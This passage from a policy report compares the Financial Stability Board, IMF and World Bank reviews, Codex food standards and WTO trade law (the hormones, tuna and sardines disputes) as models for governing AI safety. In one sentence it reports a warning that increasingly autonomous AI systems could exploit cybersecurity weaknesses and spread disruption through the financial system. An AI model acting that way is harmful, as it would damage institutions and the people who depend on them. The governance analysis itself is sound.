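The IMF and the World Bank check the result through their Financial Sector Assessment Program, which began in 1999. The IMF reviews rich countries by itself, and the two institutions review developing and emerging economies together. Their staff read a country's laws, interview supervisors and bankers, and may grade the country on each principle. According to SEACEN, a research and training center for Asian central banks, the teams apply such standards to banking, securities, payment systems, deposit insurance and money laundering controls. FSB members use the published reports as evidence when they review one another.

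The assessors did not write the standards, and this has caused some friction. IMF staff wanted more freedom to apply only the parts of a standard that mattered most for a country's stability. The IMF's *Use of Supervisory Standards in FSAPs* records that the standard setters advised against grading a country on a selection of principles. Presumably they feared that grades on different selections would not be comparable. IMF staff consulted the World Bank and briefed the FSB's implementation committee, so the board at least gave everyone a place to discuss the problem.

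### What the division of labor achieves

Each participant does what its founders already empowered it to do. The Basel Committee has expertise in banking, governments can make law, and the IMF and the World Bank include nearly every country as a member and regularly send staff to visit them. The FSB contributes a list of priorities and a meeting place. No organization has to transfer powers to another, so the "principle of speciality" from the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons causes no difficulty.

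The participants can all use the Core Principles for different purposes, provided they agree on the text. The IMF cares about weak banks because a banking crisis can drain a country's reserves, while the World Bank cares because a crisis sets back development. Securities regulators want to protect investors.

The drawback is that nobody in the chain can compel a government to act. In the Financial Stability Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its chair, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, acknowledges that a review of fifteen years of reforms showed that implementation had slowed. For example, most jurisdictions have finished their credit risk rules under Basel III, the Basel Committee's detailed rules on bank capital, but large gaps remain on market risk, the danger that a bank loses money when prices move. The FSB plans to study why members do not carry out certain recommendations.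 GATT Article XV:2, by contrast, legally requires acceptance of some IMF findings, but it covers a much narrower subject.

### Countries without a seat

Twenty-five jurisdictions agree on the list of key standards, but the list affects many more. The IMF, which has 191 member countries, and the World Bank use the same standards to assess their members, according to an FSB text reproduced by Mondo Visione, a financial-markets news site. The FSB's own Key Attributes joined these standards in July 2017. A country outside the FSB can therefore have its banking law assessed against a standard it had no part in endorsing.

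A country has no legal duty to comply, but foreign investors and lenders can read its grade if the report is public. A government that needs help from the IMF or World Bank has even less choice. *The Role of the IMF and World Bank in Financial Sector Reform* (2016) attributes the two institutions' growing influence over domestic policy to the conditions they attach to money and technical assistance. The FSB also reviews non-members directly. In 2025 it examined how 37 jurisdictions, both members and non-members, had carried out its recommendations on crypto-assets. Eleven had a finished framework for crypto-asset activities, but only five had one for global stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value.

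The FSB has practical reasons to keep its membership small. Its members are home to most of the world's large financial firms, and seventy institutions can agree more easily than several hundred. But a rule designed for a bank with branches in fifty countries may be expensive for a small supervisor to apply and bring it little benefit. The supervisor's officials, who are most likely to notice this, are not in the Plenary.

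The FSB reaches about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership through its Regional Consultative Groups, which it set up in 2011. There are six, for the Americas, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. They held ten in-person meetings in 2025. An official from a member and one from a non-member co-chair each group. For instance, the governors of the South African and Zambian central banks co-chair the group for sub-Saharan Africa.

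The groups discuss FSB plans, report risks in their regions and encourage governments to implement standards. The charter requires the FSB to consult the groups when it develops standards, but they take no part in the consensus. Their coverage is uneven. The Financial Stability Board's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* lists Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which have large financial industries, but not Bangladesh or Ethiopia, which together have about 300 million people. Russia is the only FSB member in the group for the former Soviet republics, and it is staying away from FSB meetings.

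An AI board with a similar membership would face the same complaint. Consultation would usefully let non-member countries report harms and comment on drafts, but it would not let them take part in decisions.

### A looser arrangement for tax

The Platform for Collaboration on Tax joins the IMF, the OECD, the UN and the World Bank. The OECD's *Illustrative examples of IO Practices* describes the platform's purpose as closer cooperation on international tax and less duplication. Staff of the four organizations regularly discuss how to design and implement tax standards. They also write joint guidance and help developing countries build up their tax administrations.

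The Platform has no seats for finance ministries or tax authorities, so it needs far less negotiation than the FSB. It also does less, with no peer reviews and no list of standards that governments have promised to adopt. It could not settle the field's main dispute, which is over who should write the rules. Many developing countries think the OECD's rules favor rich countries. In late 2023, when the four secretariats had been cooperating through the Platform for more than seven years, the UN General Assembly voted to begin work on its own tax convention.

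Organizations working on AI could quickly set up a similar platform of secretariats, since it would mainly need their managers' agreement. It would help them avoid giving a government contradictory advice, but it could not settle disagreements among their members about who should set safety rules.

### Proposals for an AI stability board

The best-known proposal comes from *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who headed Inflection AI at the time. The paper calls for three new arrangements. A scientific panel would establish the facts about AI, an arms-control regime would keep the United States and China from an all-out race, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to dangerous disruptions. National regulators and international standard setters would support this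 board, as they do the FSB.

Their board would deal directly with large AI companies, which they compare to the banks whose failure could bring down others. This would make it harder for a company to escape oversight by moving its headquarters. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. They accept that this means some online censorship.

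These powers go far beyond the FSB's. The FSB cannot direct national authorities, and it may invite companies to particular sessions but does not admit them as members. Bremmer and Suleyman copy the FSB's composition but add powers that governments would probably have to grant by treaty. Suleyman also led a company of the kind that would gain access to the board. Still, both men warn that companies could capture their regulators, and they would leave the final veto with states.

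Bremmer and Suleyman's own account of the risk makes the FSB's voluntary method look inadequate for AI. They argue that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country or company, because a single dangerous model could do enormous damage anywhere. Partial compliance is tolerable in banking because each bank that holds more capital makes the system somewhat safer. If they are right about AI, an AI board whose members implement its standards late and unevenly would leave much of the danger in place.

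A narrower mandate would help. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), an article by the same two authors for the IMF's magazine, stresses that AI governance involves more than one problem. The FSB has a single objective, financial stability, and its members can usually tell whether a subject belongs to it. A board responsible for arms races, disinformation and unsafe models would constantly argue about its scope, but one confined to severe risks from the most capable models might avoid this.

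Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) takes a more modest view. After a workshop with experts on six international institutions, the company concluded that governing AI requires several functions and that no single institution is the right model. It credits the FSB with one of these functions, managing new risks to global stability. Microsoft has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, but separating the functions makes the FSB comparison easier to test, because one can ask who would perform each of them.

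### Who would fill the seats

| Role | In finance | Nearest candidates for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities | Finance ministries, central banks, regulators | AI safety institutes, technology ministries, the EU's AI Office | Most institutes cannot make or enforce rules |
| Standard setters | Basel Committee, IOSCO, insurance supervisors | ISO, IEC and ITU for technical standards; the G7 for its code of conduct | Agreed limits for dangerous capabilities |
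| Assessors of countries | IMF and World Bank | UNESCO, in part | Authority and staff to judge a country's oversight of AI safety |
| Political sponsor | G20 leaders | G7, G20 or UN | Agreement on which of them should lead |
| Host and main funder | BIS | OECD or a UN agency | A source of money as steady as the BIS |

Candidates for the standard setters' seats are the easiest to find. Microsoft pointed to the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Deciding what the standards should contain is harder. A bank supervisor can measure capital against a required minimum, but AI researchers still disagree about which test results should stop a company from releasing a model.

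Central banks and bank supervisors had decades of experience and legal powers before they formed the FSB, so when they agreed on a standard in Basel, they could apply it at home. AI safety institutes, by contrast, mostly test models and advise, though the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. An institute without legal powers might agree to a standard on the board and then have to persuade another ministry to put it into force.

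AI has almost no equivalent of the IMF and the World Bank, which assess how well governments supervise their financial sectors. The OECD has worked on monitoring the G7 code, but that monitoring covers companies that choose to adopt it. Safety institutes test models, not whether a government supervises its developers properly. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, helps governments assess how ready they are to apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. This is the closest to a country review, but it covers much more than safety and depends on the government's cooperation.

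The FSB itself covers a small part of the field, since it can recommend how a bank should use a model but has no mandate over the decision to release it. *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (Noonan and Hertzberg, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the FSB was collecting information from its members about the risks of the Mythos model. In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed twelve sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, Bailey later urged regulators worldwide to prioritize the safe release of advanced models. He warned that increasingly autonomous systems could exploit cybersecurity weaknesses and spread disruption through the financial system.

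The IMF and the World Bank could probably go a little further without any new treaty. In their existing country reviews, they could examine how well a country supervises its banks' use of AI, because that supervision affects financial stability. They would have much weaker grounds for grading how the country supervises the companies that build AI models.

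## Food safety standards named in a trade treaty

A government that ignores a standard endorsed by the FSB risks little more than a poor review. Standards for food, animal health and plant health are also formally voluntary, but a trade treaty has given them legal consequences since January 1995. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) names three outside bodies that set these standards. If a country's import rules are stricter than the standards, another government can make it defend those rules before a WTO panel.

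The SPS Agreement's reference to the three bodies' standards is much broader than GATT Article XV:2, which obliges WTO members to accept a few kinds of IMF findings. It covers thousands of standards, including those written after governments signed the agreement.

### How the reference works

Paragraph 3 of Annex A names the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food safety, the International Office of Epizootics for animal health, and the secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention for plant health. The animal health body now calls itself the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), but its *Draft Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) gives the old French name as its statutory one, so the treaty still identifies it correctly. The same three bodies still hold these roles, according to the Council of the European Union's *International standard setting in the food chain area*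 (2025).

Codex, for example, allows up to 10 micrograms of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, in each kilogram of pork muscle. If an importing country sets the same limit, Article 3.2 of the SPS Agreement deems its rule necessary to protect health and presumes it consistent with both that agreement and GATT. A government that challenges the rule has to overcome that presumption.

A country may also set a lower limit or ban the drug. Article 3.3 permits this if the country has a scientific justification, or if it has chosen a higher level of protection in accordance with Article 5. Under Article 5.1 the country must base its rule on a risk assessment, and under Article 5.6 the rule must not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires. Article 5.7 makes an exception where the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country may act provisionally on the information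 it has, but it must look for more and review the rule within a reasonable time.

The agreement does not require countries to regulate ractopamine. Its duties apply to the rules a government chooses to have, so a country does not breach it by keeping weak food laws.

As with any treaty reference, none of the three bodies had to sign anything. An archived WTO page from 2008 describes close cooperation with the WHO, one of Codex's two parent organizations, but "no formal agreement" with it.

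### A commission with two parents

The WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's agency for food and farming, created Codex in 1963 as a joint program to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade.

Neither of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's parent organizations, the WHO and the FAO, could easily pursue both aims alone. The WHO's mandate is health, so it has little reason to define foods such as mayonnaise. The FAO's mandate is to improve nutrition and the production and distribution of food, and it lacks the WHO's authority on medicine. Together they can cover the whole subject. At its 1995 session, the Commission discussed pesticide residues, the egg yolk content of mayonnaise and the description of avocados.

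FAO and WHO, the parent organizations of Codex, have kept a good deal of control over it. They must confirm its budget, and both Directors-General must approve changes to its rules of procedure. The Directors-General also make the final choice of experts for the panels that advise Codex.

One such panel is the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, which also assesses veterinary drugs. Its toxicologists typically look for the largest dose that causes no effect in animals or people and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. The result is an acceptable daily intake, and the experts recommend residue limits that should keep consumers below it. Governments then decide whether to adopt those limits in the Commission, where each member country has one vote.

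The 1995 session also gave a small example of how a mandate can limit a standards body. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe had long written standards for fresh fruit and vegetables, but the UN's chief lawyer advised that, as a regional commission, it could not set up bodies to write worldwide standards without explicit authority from the Economic and Social Council. Codex members therefore widened the remit of their own committee on tropical produce to cover all fresh produce, by deleting the word "Tropical". Codex could then take the European texts and recommend them worldwide.

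### From voluntary acceptance to contested votes

Before the WTO existed, a Codex standard had effect in a country only if the government accepted it, and few governments told Codex whether they had. The Codex Alimentarius Commission based its 1991 summary of acceptances of food standards on replies from five countries: Cuba, Iran, Morocco, New Zealand and Thailand. Two years later, according to the Commission, about 10 percent of members had notified it of acceptances under the revised procedure for pesticide limits.

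The SPS Agreement made a government's acceptance of a standard much less important. A country could now face a complaint for departing from a standard it had voted against and never accepted.

Six months after the agreement took effect, the Commission met in Rome to consider limits for five growth hormones used in cattle. The European Community had banned such hormones since 1988, including in imported meat, while the United States and other exporters used them. The European governments wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year, but their motion to adjourn failed by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

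The European Community's observer said that the secret ballot contradicted Codex's promises of openness and cast doubt on the value of its standards. He also warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several European governments dissociated themselves from the warning, and the United Kingdom dissociated itself from his whole statement.

At the same session, the Europeans won a delay on bovine somatotropin, a synthetic hormone that makes cows give more milk. The vote to adjourn was 33 to 31, with 6 abstentions. Twenty years later, Codex had still not adopted a limit. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) recounts that a third assessment by the expert committee also failed to settle the matter.

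At the same session, France reserved its position on several standards for cereals and pulses because their optional provisions could serve as a reference for the WTO. Members complained that the meeting was too short, since many subjects needed longer debate now that Codex standards had "new relevance" under the WTO agreements. At a later session, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, some delegations wanted to retitle a set of guidelines to avoid unexpected WTO consequences. The WTO's representative replied that titles would probably make no difference.

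The quarrel over hormones predates the treaty. The Codex Commission voted against hormone limits in 1991, though trade negotiators were already drafting the SPS Agreement by then. Winning a Codex vote mattered more from 1995, because an exporting country could then rely on a Codex standard before a WTO panel.

### The hormones dispute

The new Codex limits did not formally change the European ban. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the limits were not binding on Codex members (Hansard, 1995). Three months later the United States began WTO proceedings against the ban, and Canada soon followed.

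The panel ruled against the European Community in 1997, partly because the ban did not conform to the Codex limits. In January 1998 the Appellate Body rejected that part of the reasoning. Article 3.1 requires members to "base" their rules on international standards, and the panel had read this as a duty to conform to them. The Appellate Body said this reading would turn Codex's recommendations into binding law, and it would not assume that governments had intended this. It also held that choosing a higher level of protection is a country's right in itself, and that the complaining governments first had to make a case that the right had been misused.

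The Community lost anyway, because it had no adequate risk assessment under Article 5.1. Its studies dealt mainly with whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, and did not examine the residues that remain in meat when farmers use the hormones to make cattle grow. The Appellate Body did not insist on a numerical estimate of risk, and it accepted that a government could rely on a respectable minority of scientists. But it did require research into the danger that the ban was supposed to prevent, and an appeal to precaution could not replace that research.

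Codex had no standard for melengestrol acetate, one of the six hormones in the case, and the ban still failed. So the duty to assess risk did more to decide the dispute than the Codex standards did, although the WTO describes those standards as an important reference point. An AI agreement with a similar duty might have considerable force even before any AI standard existed.

The ruling did not end the ban. In 1999 the United States and Canada obtained permission to raise tariffs on European goods, worth 116.8 million US dollars and 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year respectively. Ten years later the parties began to settle the dispute with a quota for hormone-free beef. Even when a treaty refers to a standard, a large economy may choose to bear retaliatory tariffs rather than comply.

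### Ractopamine, and the rarity of votes

In 2012, after two years without consensus, the Commission faced the same kind of choice over ractopamine. A Codex limit would make it easier for the United States and other exporters to challenge countries that allowed no residue, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*.

Ghana asked for a vote, and this time the European Union requested the secret ballot. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41 and to vote on adoption by 68 to 64. They then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

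The Europeans kept their ban on the drug. Draft conclusions in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) said that the WTO agreements had given Codex standards "increased legal relevance", and that adopting them by such slim majorities undermined their credibility. The draft cited both doubts about the drug's safety and ethical concerns about animal treatment. It suggested that Codex stop work early on standards with no prospect of consensus. Some delegations also wanted any unavoidable vote to require a large majority.

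American officials, by contrast, thought the expert committee had settled most of the scientific questions and that the remaining objections were mostly not about science. Since the SPS Agreement requires scientific grounds for a stricter rule, a government whose real objection is ethical has a reason to present it as scientific. This probably makes it harder for experts to reach a conclusion that everyone accepts.

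Codex still holds a few contested votes, which concern drugs that large exporters use and large importers prohibit. In 2023 it adopted limits for zilpaterol, another growth promoter, by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions. According to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023), members made all the other decisions at that session by consensus, including the adoption of 426 pesticide limits.

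### Links that support the treaty

Under Article 12.3, the committee of WTO members that runs the SPS Agreement must also stay in close contact with all three bodies. For example, the secretariat for plant protection took an active part in the committee's working groups in 2023 (WTO, 2024).

The WTO lists only the animal health body, WOAH, as having a formal cooperation agreement of this kind. It dates the agreement to July 1998, more than three years after the treaty reference took effect. WOAH probably has a separate agreement because it is an independent intergovernmental organization, founded in 1924, whereas Codex and the plant protection secretariat work within UN agencies. The treaty had already given WOAH's standards their legal weight, so the agreement cannot be the source of it.

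A poor country gains little from a presumption in favor of Codex limits if it cannot afford a laboratory to check its exports against them. The Standards and Trade Development Facility, which the WTO runs jointly with the World Bank, the FAO, the WHO and WOAH, helps developing countries set up and apply health standards for trade. The five partners also use it to share information about the technical help they give. An AI arrangement would need something similar, since few governments can test advanced models themselves.

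### What a clause for AI would need

WTO members could not simply add an AI body to the existing list. Annex A of the SPS Agreement lets their committee identify further organizations, but only for matters the agreement covers, which are risks from pests, diseases, additives, contaminants and toxins. Most AI products would come under a separate agreement on technical barriers to trade, which refers to international standards without naming any body that writes them.

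WTO members would therefore have to amend an existing agreement or write a new one. An amendment that changes members' rights and duties takes effect only once two-thirds of them have accepted it, and then only for those that have. The first amendment to a WTO agreement, on access to medicines, took from 2005 to 2017 to reach that threshold. The WTO's new agreement on fishing subsidies reached it a little over three years after its adoption in 2022, but negotiating the agreement had taken two decades. Because many customers use AI models over the internet, the text would also have to cover services, which the SPS Agreement does not.

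A smaller group of countries could act first through their own trade agreement. The Jean Monnet Program (2006) describes a clause in NAFTA, the former trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States, that gave a similar presumption to health rules based on international standards. Such a clause binds only the countries that sign it, so exporters elsewhere could not rely on it.

The clause would also have to name a suitable body. Annex A requires any organization added to the SPS list to be "open for membership to all Members" of the WTO. An invitation-only network of safety institutes would fail that test, as would an organization that Hong Kong or Taiwan could not join. The body must also write standards under an established procedure, because a trade panel cannot apply a finding about one model as a general rule.

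Two existing organizations could found a joint commission modeled on Codex if each had part of the necessary mandate. Creating the body would then not require a new treaty, but the trade clause would still be needed. Both organizations' governing bodies would have to agree. If the WHO were one of them, the terms in its *Agreements with Other Intergovernmental Organizations* would require it to inform the UN's Economic and Social Council before concluding any formal agreement.

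The hardest requirement to meet is agreed risk science. Food toxicologists have a common method for setting limits from experiments, but they can still disagree about the data. The ractopamine limits relied partly on a study of six men, which European food safety scientists considered too weak a basis. AI researchers have no equivalent of a dose. They can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task in a test, but they have no accepted way to convert that rate into a probability of harm once millions of people use the model. Without one, a panel could hardly tell whether a government's stricter rule was based on a proper assessment or meant to protect its own AI companies.

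### Whether legal force is worth the delay

The case for such a clause is that it would make standards matter in countries that never accepted them individually. It would also cover new standards automatically, which is useful because AI changes quickly. Small countries would gain the most, because a government without its own experts could adopt the international standard, restrict unsafe products, and leave the complaining country to show why the restriction is unjustified.

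The same features give governments a reason to fight over every draft. A country can let a standard it dislikes pass and then ignore it if the standard has no legal effect, but once trade penalties may follow, its delegates have to stop the standard or weaken it. Bovine somatotropin has not changed during decades of argument over it, but an AI safety standard delayed by even two years might describe models that nobody uses any more.

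A higher voting threshold would protect the credibility of standards but result in fewer of them. If Codex had required two-thirds of the votes cast, all three growth promoter decisions would have failed. The hormone limits received 53 percent, ractopamine 51 percent and zilpaterol 64 percent.

Using the SPS Agreement as a model for AI also raises a safety concern, because the agreement protects governments whose rules match the international standard but requires those with stricter rules to justify them. If governments compromised on a weak AI standard, countries that wanted stricter rules would have to defend them with risk assessments that the science may not yet support. An exception like Article 5.7 would help if its "reasonable period of time" were long enough for research on AI risk to produce results.

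A clause giving legal force to limits on dangerous capabilities looks premature, but one that began with test methods alone might be feasible sooner. The SPS Agreement's reference to Codex covers methods of analysis and sampling as well as residue limits. Under an AI clause covering only test methods, governments would have to use the agreed method or justify another, but each would decide for itself which results were too dangerous to allow.

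## When a standard counts as international in trade law

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers most goods with AI in them. Unlike the SPS Agreement, it does not name the bodies whose standards it favors. When governments disagree about a standard, a dispute panel has to decide whether it is "international", and the decision depends largely on who was allowed to join the body that wrote it.

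A new AI safety body could therefore give its standards legal weight without an amendment to WTO law, but it would need the right membership rules in place before it started drafting.

### What governments must do with a standard

The TBT Agreement distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary. Both set out product characteristics or production methods. A law that requires household robots to stop when they touch a person is a technical regulation, but the same requirement is a standard if ISO publishes it and manufacturers are free to ignore it.

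Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate objective. The article's examples are national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety or the environment. Where relevant international standards exist "or their completion is imminent", Article 2.4 requires governments to use them, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations. Governments may depart from a standard only if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate means of achieving their objective.

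The words about imminent completion could matter a good deal for AI, because lawmakers and standards committees often work on the same subject at the same time. A government cannot avoid the duty by passing its law a few weeks before the committee finishes.

Under Article 2.5, if a regulation is in accordance with a relevant international standard, a panel must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complaining government has to prove otherwise. But the presumption covers only regulations that pursue an objective named in Article 2.2. A rule meant to stop AI products from injuring people would qualify, but a rule against biased hiring software has an aim that Article 2.2 does not mention, so a government could not be sure of the presumption even if it copied an ISO standard word for word.

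Article 5.4 contains a similar duty for testing and certification, with somewhat wider exceptions, including national security. Governments that require proof of compliance must base their procedures on the relevant guides of international standardizing bodies. This is probably the easiest way into trade law for an AI safety body, whose main product is likely to be test methods. Under another rule in Article 5, when a producer changes a product that has already passed, the authorities may recheck only what they need to be confident that it still complies. This rule fits AI awkwardly, because regulators and developers could argue for a long time about how much retesting a model needs if its developer updates it every month.

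### The definition of an international body

Annex 1 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines an international body as one "whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all Members". A body open to only some WTO members is regional, and governments have no duty under Article 2.4 to use its standards.

The distinction between regional and international standards already affects AI. The European Union has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations, to write standards that support its AI Act. Both organizations draw their full members from European countries, so their standards are regional regardless of quality. If ISO and the IEC publish a standard on the same subject, other governments could ask why the European Union did not use it.

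The one-line definition in Annex 1 says little about how an international body should work. In 2000 the TBT Committee, in which all WTO members sit, adopted a decision with six principles for developing international standards. The decision is reprinted in a compilation by the WTO (2017), which also contains the committee's guidelines on observer status for intergovernmental organizations. The principles are as follows:

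- Transparency means that the body publishes its plans, drafts and results, and allows enough time for written comments.
- Openness means that the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part without discrimination, both in setting policy and at every stage of drafting.
- Impartiality and consensus mean that the procedure favors no supplier, country or region, and that the body tries to reconcile conflicting views.
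- Effectiveness and relevance mean that standards meet actual regulatory and market needs and do not distort competition.
- Coherence means that the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies.
- The development dimension means that the body looks for ways to help developing countries take part.

The principle of coherence is an obstacle for new standards bodies. ISO, the IEC and the ITU already write AI standards, so a newcomer covering the same subjects would have to show that it was not simply adding a competing text.

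### The dolphin-safe label

For twelve years it was unclear how much legal force the 2000 decision had. The answer came in a dispute over canned tuna.

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna tend to swim beneath dolphins, so fishing crews can find the tuna by chasing the dolphins and surrounding both with a large net. American law barred tuna caught this way from carrying a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico's fleet relied on the method and wanted the label, because unlabeled tuna was hard to sell to American shoppers. The United States and Mexico were both parties to a regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), which defined dolphin-safe to allow the method as long as no dolphin was killed or seriously hurt. Mexico argued that this definition was a relevant international standard and that the United States had broken Article 2.4 by not using it.

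Another question in the case was whether the label rules were a technical regulation, since companies could sell tuna without the label. Crowley and Howse, in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, describe the American measure as monitoring and enforcing a private voluntary label. The panel still treated the measure as mandatory, though one of its three members disagreed, and the Appellate Body upheld the majority. A law on who may call an AI product "safe" could likewise count as a technical regulation, even if companies were free to sell products without the claim.

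In 2011 the panel accepted the AIDCP definition as an international standard but found that Mexico had not shown the definition to be effective and appropriate for American objectives, so the United States won the point. The United States appealed anyway, presumably because it did not want the rules of a small treaty body to count as international standards in later cases.

In the WTO's *United States* (2012), the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that the AIDCP was international. The AIDCP's parties could invite any state or regional organization to join, and Mexico called the invitation a "formality". The Appellate Body accepted that an invitation might be a formality if it followed automatically whenever a WTO member expressed interest. But the AIDCP's parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus, so any one of them could keep an applicant out. Mexico's claim that no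 other country had asked to join made no difference.

The report also requires a body to be open at every stage of a standard's development, so it cannot draft the standard with a closed membership and admit everyone else once the text is finished. Its membership rules must not put some WTO members at a disadvantage in practice, even if the written rules treat everyone alike.

The Appellate Body based much of this on the 2000 decision. An earlier panel had dismissed the decision as a "policy statement of preference". In 2012 the Appellate Body held that it could count as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties, which interpreters of the original text must take into account under the general law of treaties. All WTO members sit on the committee and had adopted the decision by consensus. WTO members can apparently shape the meaning of a trade treaty through a committee decision, without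 parliaments having to ratify the change. A similar decision on AI standards would be much quicker than an amendment, although a single government could block it.

*Tuna* (2012), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, objected that the WTO itself would fail this test. Countries cannot join the WTO just by expressing interest. They must negotiate terms with the existing members, who then decide whether to admit them. The post concludes that WTO law now sets stricter requirements for informal standards than for formal international law. This is a fair description, but there is a good reason for the difference, because a treaty binds only the governments that join it, whereas Article 2.4 obliges all WTO members to use a standard as a basis for their rules, including members that had no part in writing it.

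### What recognition requires

As well as having open membership, the body must have "recognized activities in standardization". The Appellate Body was more lenient on this requirement, allowing the recognition to come from either WTO members or national standards bodies. Participation by many countries is good evidence of recognition, but recognition by the participants alone might not be sufficient. WTO members must at least know, or have reason to expect, that the body writes standards.

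Standard-setting does not have to be the body's main function. The body can qualify after producing only one standard, even if that standard is not widely used. It also does not have to be an organization with a constitution and its own administration. The panel had required this, but the Appellate Body pointed out that the TBT Agreement uses the word "body", which means a legal or administrative entity with specific tasks and composition. This requirement is easier to meet than the legal personality an organization needs to sign a treaty, and an AI safety body without a founding treaty might meet it.

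A body can strengthen its case that its standards are international by following the six principles and publicizing its work. If it announces its drafts, other governments can hardly claim later that they did not know it was writing standards.

The United States still lost the tuna dispute, because its label rules discriminated against Mexican tuna. The rules were strict about setting nets around dolphins in the eastern Pacific but less strict about dangers to dolphins from other fishing methods elsewhere. The United States revised them twice before the Appellate Body accepted them in 2018. Article 2.1, which forbids such discrimination, applies whether or not an international standard exists. A government that tested foreign AI products more strictly than comparable domestic ones therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the body that wrote the standard was not international.

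### What the sardines dispute settled

A case that Peru won ten years before the tuna ruling shows what governments must do once a standard counts as international. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. Peru exported a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard allowed sellers to use the name for that fish and nineteen other species if they added a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". Because the dispute was about the fish's name rather than its safety, it came under the TBT Agreement, even though Codex had written the standard.

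The European Communities argued that the Codex standard was not relevant because their regulation dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus*, while the standard also covered other fish. The WTO Appellate Body took "relevant" in its ordinary sense, as bearing on the matter in hand. It compared the European argument to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 does not relate to people under 16. A law that defines which AI systems may be sold as medical devices would likewise concern the systems it excludes.

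The European Communities also argued that it had used the standard as a basis because it had followed the part about *Sardina pilchardus*. But a government must take account of every part of the standard that bears on its rule. The European Communities proposed that a "rational relationship" between standard and regulation should be enough. The Appellate Body rejected this and required a very close relationship. It did not fully define that relationship, but a regulation that contradicts a standard clearly does not use it as a basis. The European regulation contradicted the Codex standard by banning a name that the standard allowed.

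The panel gave the exception's two terms different meanings. A standard is ineffective if it does not achieve the government's objective, and inappropriate if the kind of means it uses is not especially suitable for that objective. Europe's stated aims were market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, and all three depended on the claim that European consumers understood "sardines" to mean only one species of fish. The panel did not find this established for most member countries.

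The panel had put the burden of proving the exception on Europe. According to InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental law, the Appellate Body reversed this, so Peru had to show that the standard was effective and appropriate. Peru had already supplied enough evidence to do so. Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* reports that Europe also argued that only a few countries had approved the standard and that it was under review, but this argument failed too.

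The burden of proof favors governments that want strict AI rules. If an international standard requires developers to test a product for two dangerous uses and a country requires tests for five, an exporting country that complains has to show that testing for two would achieve the regulating country's objective. In the tuna case, Mexico could not show that the AIDCP definition would achieve the United States' objectives, because the panel measured it against the level of protection that the United States had chosen. The TBT Agreement also doesn't separately require each rule to be based on a risk assessment, as Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement does, although available scientific information is one of the considerations in judging risk. A stricter AI rule would therefore be easier to defend under the TBT Agreement than under a treaty modeled on the SPS Agreement.

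The status of standards adopted by vote is less certain. In 2002 the Appellate Body held that a standard need not rest on consensus, because the drafters of the TBT Agreement had left that requirement out of a definition they otherwise took from ISO and the IEC. In 2012 the Appellate Body said it did not need to decide whether consensus was required. Consensus is one of the principles in the 2000 decision, which now carries more weight than it did in 2002. An AI safety body that adopted a standard by a narrow majority would therefore take both a legal and a political risk.

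### The checklist, with ISO, IEC and ITU as examples

Any body that wants its standards used this way can draw a short list of questions from the TBT Agreement and the two rulings.

| Question | ISO and IEC | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Are the documents voluntary and meant for repeated use? | Yes | Yes for its Recommendations, no for its Radio Regulations |
| Does an entity with specific tasks and composition approve them? | Yes, two private associations | Yes, a UN agency |
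| Can the relevant bodies of all WTO members join and take part at every stage? | Mostly, but Taiwan has no member body | Only states are full members, which leaves out Taiwan and Hong Kong |
| Do WTO members recognize the body's standards work? | Yes, the TBT Agreement itself relies on them | Very probably |
| Does the body follow the six principles? | It claims to, and has drafting rules for the purpose | It claims to |
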